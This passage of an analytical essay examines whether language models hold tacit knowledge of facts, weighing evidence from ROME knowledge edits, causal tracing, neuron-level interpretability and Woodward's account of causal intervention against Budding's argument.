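In some anecdotal cases, an edit had wider consequences. Budding mentions a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. GPT-2 XL, after an edit that made Pierre Curie a physician, named the physician Joseph Lister as his collaborator. These details go beyond paraphrases of the inserted facts. But a loose association between the tower and the word "Berlin", or between Curie and medicine, could produce such sentences without any representation of where the tower is or what Curie did.

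Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of edits systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024). They made about 5,000 edits and asked about other facts that should change as a result. For example, if an edit gives someone a new parent, that person may also have new siblings. Editing methods, including ROME, often failed to make these further changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best overall. This suggests that the models could work out many of the consequences, and that part of the problem was how the editing methods inserted the fact.

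In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues criticized the view that MLP weights store facts like a key–value memory. They found that edits often did not carry over to reversed statements or synonyms, and that the same methods could change a model's grammatical behaviour. They concluded that MLP weights store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge. The grammatical result need not count against Budding's view, because grammar is the classic case of tacit knowledge, but the failures with reversal and synonyms are a more serious problem for it.

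Findings by Verma and colleagues and by Choe and colleagues suggest similar limits in newer models. An English edit to Llama-3.1-8B can have little direct effect on the Hindi answer, and an edit to an MLP matrix in a Qwen-based model may miss much of what produces the answer.

### One fact or many connected facts

Whether these failures count against tacit knowledge depends on which pattern is being considered. Davies's definition doesn't require the model to use one fact to work out another, so failing the Louvre test counts only against a richer kind of knowledge that does.

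Failing to carry an edit over to the reversed statement is different, because the reversal states the same fact, and Budding says that a change to the common factor should affect all outputs that refer to that fact. Budding could restrict the pattern to sentences that name the landmark and ask for the city. But if researchers can narrow the pattern whenever a model fails, any model will eventually pass, and even the memorizer is systematic if the pattern contains only one sentence. The meaning of the sentences has to determine the pattern. By that standard, the failures with reversal and synonyms count against tacit knowledge of a single fact.

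Some networks do connect their representations in the richer way. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations with near-perfect accuracy. When they changed the representation of one square, for example from occupied to empty, the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board. One change had the right consequences for other outputs, as Budding's Louvre test requires. However, the researchers changed activations during a single game, not a fact stored in the weights, and an Othello board is far simpler than the real world.

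### Other standards for knowledge and understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding brings different descriptions of a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, under one feature. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as the bridge's location in San Francisco. Principled understanding replaces many memorized cases with a rule that generates them, as in the network that learned to add.

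Budding's tacit knowledge of a fact is closest to what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding. But they build that level on conceptual understanding, so they also expect the model to recognize an entity, such as a bridge, under different descriptions, and ROME's scores don't establish that it can. Beckmann and Queloz's highest level of understanding is mostly irrelevant to Budding's examples, since no rule generates the capitals of countries. A model has to memorize that Paris is the capital of France. For Budding, this is compatible with tacit knowledge as long as the model memorizes the fact once and not separately for each sentence that expresses it.

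The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul describe two kinds of knowledge, one less demanding than Budding's and the other more so. A system that had memorized enough sentences could have some of the instrumental knowledge they grant LLMs, whatever its internal structure. The worldly knowledge they ascribe to people involves structured models of the world, and the Louvre test comes much closer to testing for this kind of knowledge than a paraphrase test does.

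Budding's paper does not seem to have a published reply yet. *Meaning is use*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites it to support the claim that LLMs genuinely understand language. But the essay takes syntactic structure to mean good grammar and causal systematicity to mean handling new inputs. A model's behaviour alone could show that it meets both conditions, whereas Budding's argument depends on how the model produces that behaviour.

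Beckmann and Queloz also give a reason to doubt that a model relies on a single common factor for each fact. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more probable, while a separate pathway from the name makes basketball more probable. This result is compatible with causal systematicity if the pathway from the name contributes to every sentence about Jordan's sport. But if different wordings relied on different pathways, no single edit would identify a component common to them all.

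## What tracing and editing leave open about where knowledge is stored

Meng and colleagues reasoned that if causal tracing had found where a model recalls facts, edits should work best there, and on average they did. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested individual facts and found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and where edits to it worked best. Budding cites this result as a reason for caution, but it matters more to the argument than her treatment suggests.

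### Where a fact traces to and where an edit works

Tracing and editing results can agree on average without agreeing for individual facts. Meng and colleagues' reasoning implies that a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 18 should be easier to rewrite there than at layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, but many of these facts had their strongest tracing effects in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

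The experimenters edited the facts with ROME at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and compared two scores for each fact and layer:

rewrite score = [P(new answer, after edit) − P(new answer, before)] / [1 − P(new answer, before)]

tracing effect = [P(right answer, restored run) − P(right answer, corrupted run)] / [P(right answer, clean run) − P(right answer, corrupted run)]

A rewrite score of 1 means the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 1. A tracing effect of 1 means restoring the MLP outputs around a given layer recovers all the probability lost to the noise. The experimenters restored five neighbouring layers at once and used the token with the largest effect.

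The correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, the two would have risen together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because the average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance is presumably the gap between the last layer and the others, and when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little left for tracing to predict. But the finding doesn't depend on this high success rate. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE questions, and with fine-tuning instead of ROME.

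They also considered whether inserting a false fact was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. They tried erasing the right answer, amplifying it, and making the model give the answer it gives when noise is added to the subject. The variant closest to causal tracing is Fact Forcing, in which they add noise to the subject's embeddings, as in the corrupted run, and edit the weights until the model gives the right answer anyway. When they made this edit by fine-tuning, the tracing effect helped a little, explaining about 3% of the variance beyond what the layer explained. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

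The erasure result is a problem for the view that tracing finds where facts are stored, because "Seattle" should be easiest to suppress where the model stores the link to Seattle. However, these erasures were also optimized edits, which can make an answer less likely by changing another part of the model, without deleting the stored link.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose three layers each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle" and nothing to the score for "Paris". If an edit makes one of them add 10 points to "Paris" instead, "Paris" wins 10 to 4. The same edit at a fourth layer, which had added nothing to either score, also succeeds, 10 to 6. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They find this puzzling because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier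 ones, and swapping layers around badly damages a transformer.

### What a successful edit can confirm

Budding concludes that causal tracing may not reliably find the causal common factor. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, still consider tracing a reasonable way to find where a model's activations carry information about a fact, and they credit it with revealing the role of the MLP layers at the subject's last token. But they doubt that a successful edit confirms the location, since edits also succeed in places where tracing finds little.

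Budding's reading does little damage to the argument. Researchers may have the wrong location for the common factor, but the paraphrase scores would still be evidence that one exists. The other reading does more damage because it leaves tracing intact but weakens the evidence from editing, which Budding relies on most. If edits at layers 5, 13 and 21 all succeed, the same test identifies three different places as the common factor for one fact.

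Budding could answer that an edit also has to carry over to paraphrases, which ROME's edits do less well in GPT-J's higher layers. This narrows the range of layers, but tracing didn't predict the paraphrase scores either. A better answer is that Davies only requires a common factor to mediate the right transitions, not to store anything. Every sentence that names the Space Needle passes through the vectors at "Needle", whichever layer holds the city. But those vectors also mediate answers about the tower's height and age, so they are a common factor for the Space Needle in general, whereas Budding requires one that is involved in no other kind of transition.

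There is newer evidence that an edited fact is not stored in the way the original was. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed ROME edits without knowing what the edits were. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of an edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's correction (cosine similarity 0.98). Deleting that piece restored the model's original next token in 87% of 310 cases, and deleting the eleven largest pieces restored it in 94.5%. The best rates were 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5.

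Subtracting the correction restores the old answer, as expected. In GPT-2 XL, the correction is so large that the new fact becomes the largest component of the matrix, and Youssef and colleagues could train the rest of the model to name the inserted answer from the edited matrix alone, with up to 99% accuracy. A matrix that holds many ordinary facts cannot hold each of them as its largest component, so the way an edited model stores "Paris" is a poor guide to how it stored "Seattle" before the edit.

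Unlearning methods can also change a model's answer without removing the knowledge behind it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The location that tracing found in GPT models also matters in masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and can use the text on both sides of each one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token still mediated recall in these models. In a GPT model, the last token of a name is the first with access to the whole name, but in a masked diffusion model every token has that access. Editing transferred less easily, because answers of several tokens caused trouble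 until the researchers also optimized the edit for partly filled-in answers. Knowing the location was not enough to make the edit work, which fits Hase and colleagues' view that localization and editing are separate problems.

### Facts spread over several places

Budding also warns that a common factor may extend over several layers, and that networks are often redundant, with various layers doing similar work. A trace might then find only part of the factor. Budding and Zednik (2024) had already raised this problem in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to match parts of a model's behaviour to structures inside it. They wrote that many layers may contribute to one function, which would make the explanation hard to interpret.

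Whether a fact is spread across layers or copied in several of them matters for tacit knowledge. If five layers each supply part of the link from the Space Needle to Seattle, and every wording uses all five, they can form one common factor, because Davies's definition doesn't confine a component to one layer. If each layer instead holds a complete copy, different wordings might rely on different copies, and the model would then have no common factor even though its answers agree. A strong edit at one layer could succeed in either case. However, removing one part of a spread-out factor should weaken the answer under every wording, while removing one copy might affect only some wordings.

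Budding and Zednik describe an experiment on induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. When researchers disabled these heads, the model became much worse at learning from examples in its prompt. The heads occur throughout the model, so this function belongs to a group of components in different places.

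Recent work also found that facts are spread across a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons, the hidden units of an MLP layer. They usually had to switch off many before a model got a fact wrong, and they found that models recall facts through several paths. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

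This partly helps Budding, who leaves open whether common factors have any meaning that people could describe. It also means that the common factor for a fact, if there is one, is probably a collection of neurons on several paths. To count as a common factor, the model would have to use the same paths for different wordings of the fact. These neurons would probably also help with other facts, which makes it harder to change one fact alone.

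### Neurons with more than one job

The blurred boundaries that Budding worries about would come from neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, which interpretability researchers call polysemantic. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

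In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because neurons grow offshoots during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

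Other groups reached compatible results by different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that researchers had used to untangle those computations. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain briefly.

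The effects of an intervention may be harder to track in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The measurement covers everything a model does with a token, so it doesn't show how many neurons a model needs for one fact.

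Even if every neuron represented a single concept, each fact would not have its own component. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes one concept, but changing it could disturb two unrelated facts. A neuron for "Seattle" would likewise be useful for facts about the Space Needle, Pike Place Market and everything else in the city.

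ROME also changes many neurons at once. The key k is the list of activations of the layer's neurons, and column i of W is the vector that neuron i contributes when it is active. With the symbols of the update formula, the edit changes that column by

Δwᵢ = (C⁻¹k*)ᵢ Λ.

The edit therefore adds a multiple of the same vector Λ to the output of every neuron with a nonzero entry in C⁻¹k*. If one of these neurons responds to towers in general, an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris may also shift the model's answers about other towers slightly towards Paris.

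If Cammarata is right, much of the overlap that Hu and colleagues measured between keys probably comes from things the subjects have in common. Edits should then disturb related facts more than random ones. The overlap would also be hard to eliminate, because a network that used entirely separate neurons for every Seattle landmark would not represent what the landmarks share. Sharing neurons may both help the network generalize and blur the boundaries of Budding's common factors.

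### Woodward's conditions and a ROME edit

Budding's 2025 paper ends by questioning whether interventions in machine learning deserve a causal interpretation at all, since they may change more than researchers intend. It points to Woodward's account as a possible source of criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that an intervention I on X must meet if it is to show whether X causes Y:

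1. I alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
2. I doesn't cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves Y's other causes unchanged, except those on the path through X.

A drug trial violates condition 2 if giving patients the pill improves their health through their expectation that it will help, rather than through the drug itself.

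For a ROME edit, I is the change to the matrix, X is the vector that the matrix returns at "Needle", and Y is the city the model names. The edit fully meets condition 1 only if the key at "Needle" equals the averaged key k*. If the key differs slightly, the old matrix still determines part of X. Conditions 2 and 4 may also fail, because the model applies the same matrix at every token. If the key at "downtown" overlaps with k*, the edit changes the output there too, which can affect the answer without passing through "Needle". Condition 3 is easy to meet, since the editor's choice of Paris affects the answer only through the edit.

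Better editing could bring ROME closer to these conditions, but even a perfect intervention would show only that the vector at "Needle" is a cause of the answer, not where the fact was stored. Many vectors between the name and the answer are causes in this sense. The account of causation is deliberately broad and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of the plant's death. A layer that stored nothing about Seattle before the edit could count as a cause once an editor made it produce "Paris".

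Causal tracing fits the conditions more closely, because it overwrites only one hidden state. Its indirect effect also matches a definition of causal effect from the same literature:

effect = Y(do X = x, B) − Y(do X = x′, B)

Here "do X = x" means an intervention sets X to x, and B is the background, the values of Y's other causes. In tracing, x is the clean hidden state, x′ is the corrupted one, and B is the rest of the corrupted run. The effect can change with the background. In a redundant model, restoring a state might matter greatly when noise has damaged everything else, but hardly at all when other copies of the same information are intact.

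A study of related methods suggests that it is hard to change how a model internally represents one property without changing how it represents others. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) measured completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes others. They found a trade-off between the two in every method they tested. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of these scores, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 would score only 0.64. They did not test weight edits like ROME's, but ROME involves a similar trade-off between changing a fact across all its wordings and leaving other facts unchanged.

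Budding takes up the problem in chapter 5 of the dissertation and evaluates published results from two intervention-based methods in chapter 6. Budding considers what makes an intervention truly causal an open question, and told Cursor that one could write a whole dissertation on it.

Budding and Zednik discuss causal abstraction analysis, a method that could test for a common factor without assuming that it sits in one place. Researchers start with a simple causal model of how a network might solve a task. To add three numbers, for example, the network might add the first two and then add the third to their sum. They then search the network for a pattern of activity that plays the role of the intermediate sum, and make matching changes in the network and the model to see whether both give the same results.

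For the Space Needle, the simple causal model would have a step for the city between the landmark and the answer. Researchers could look for the matching pattern across several layers of the language model, take its value from a run about the Eiffel Tower and insert it into runs about the Space Needle. If the pattern represents the city, answers that depend on the city should change however the question is worded, while answers about the Space Needle's height should stay the same. The inserted value would also come from the language model's own processing, whereas ROME optimizes a value to produce the desired answer. Budding and Zednik are unsure whether the method can scale to large models, because the number of possible causal models grows quickly with the complexity of the behaviour.
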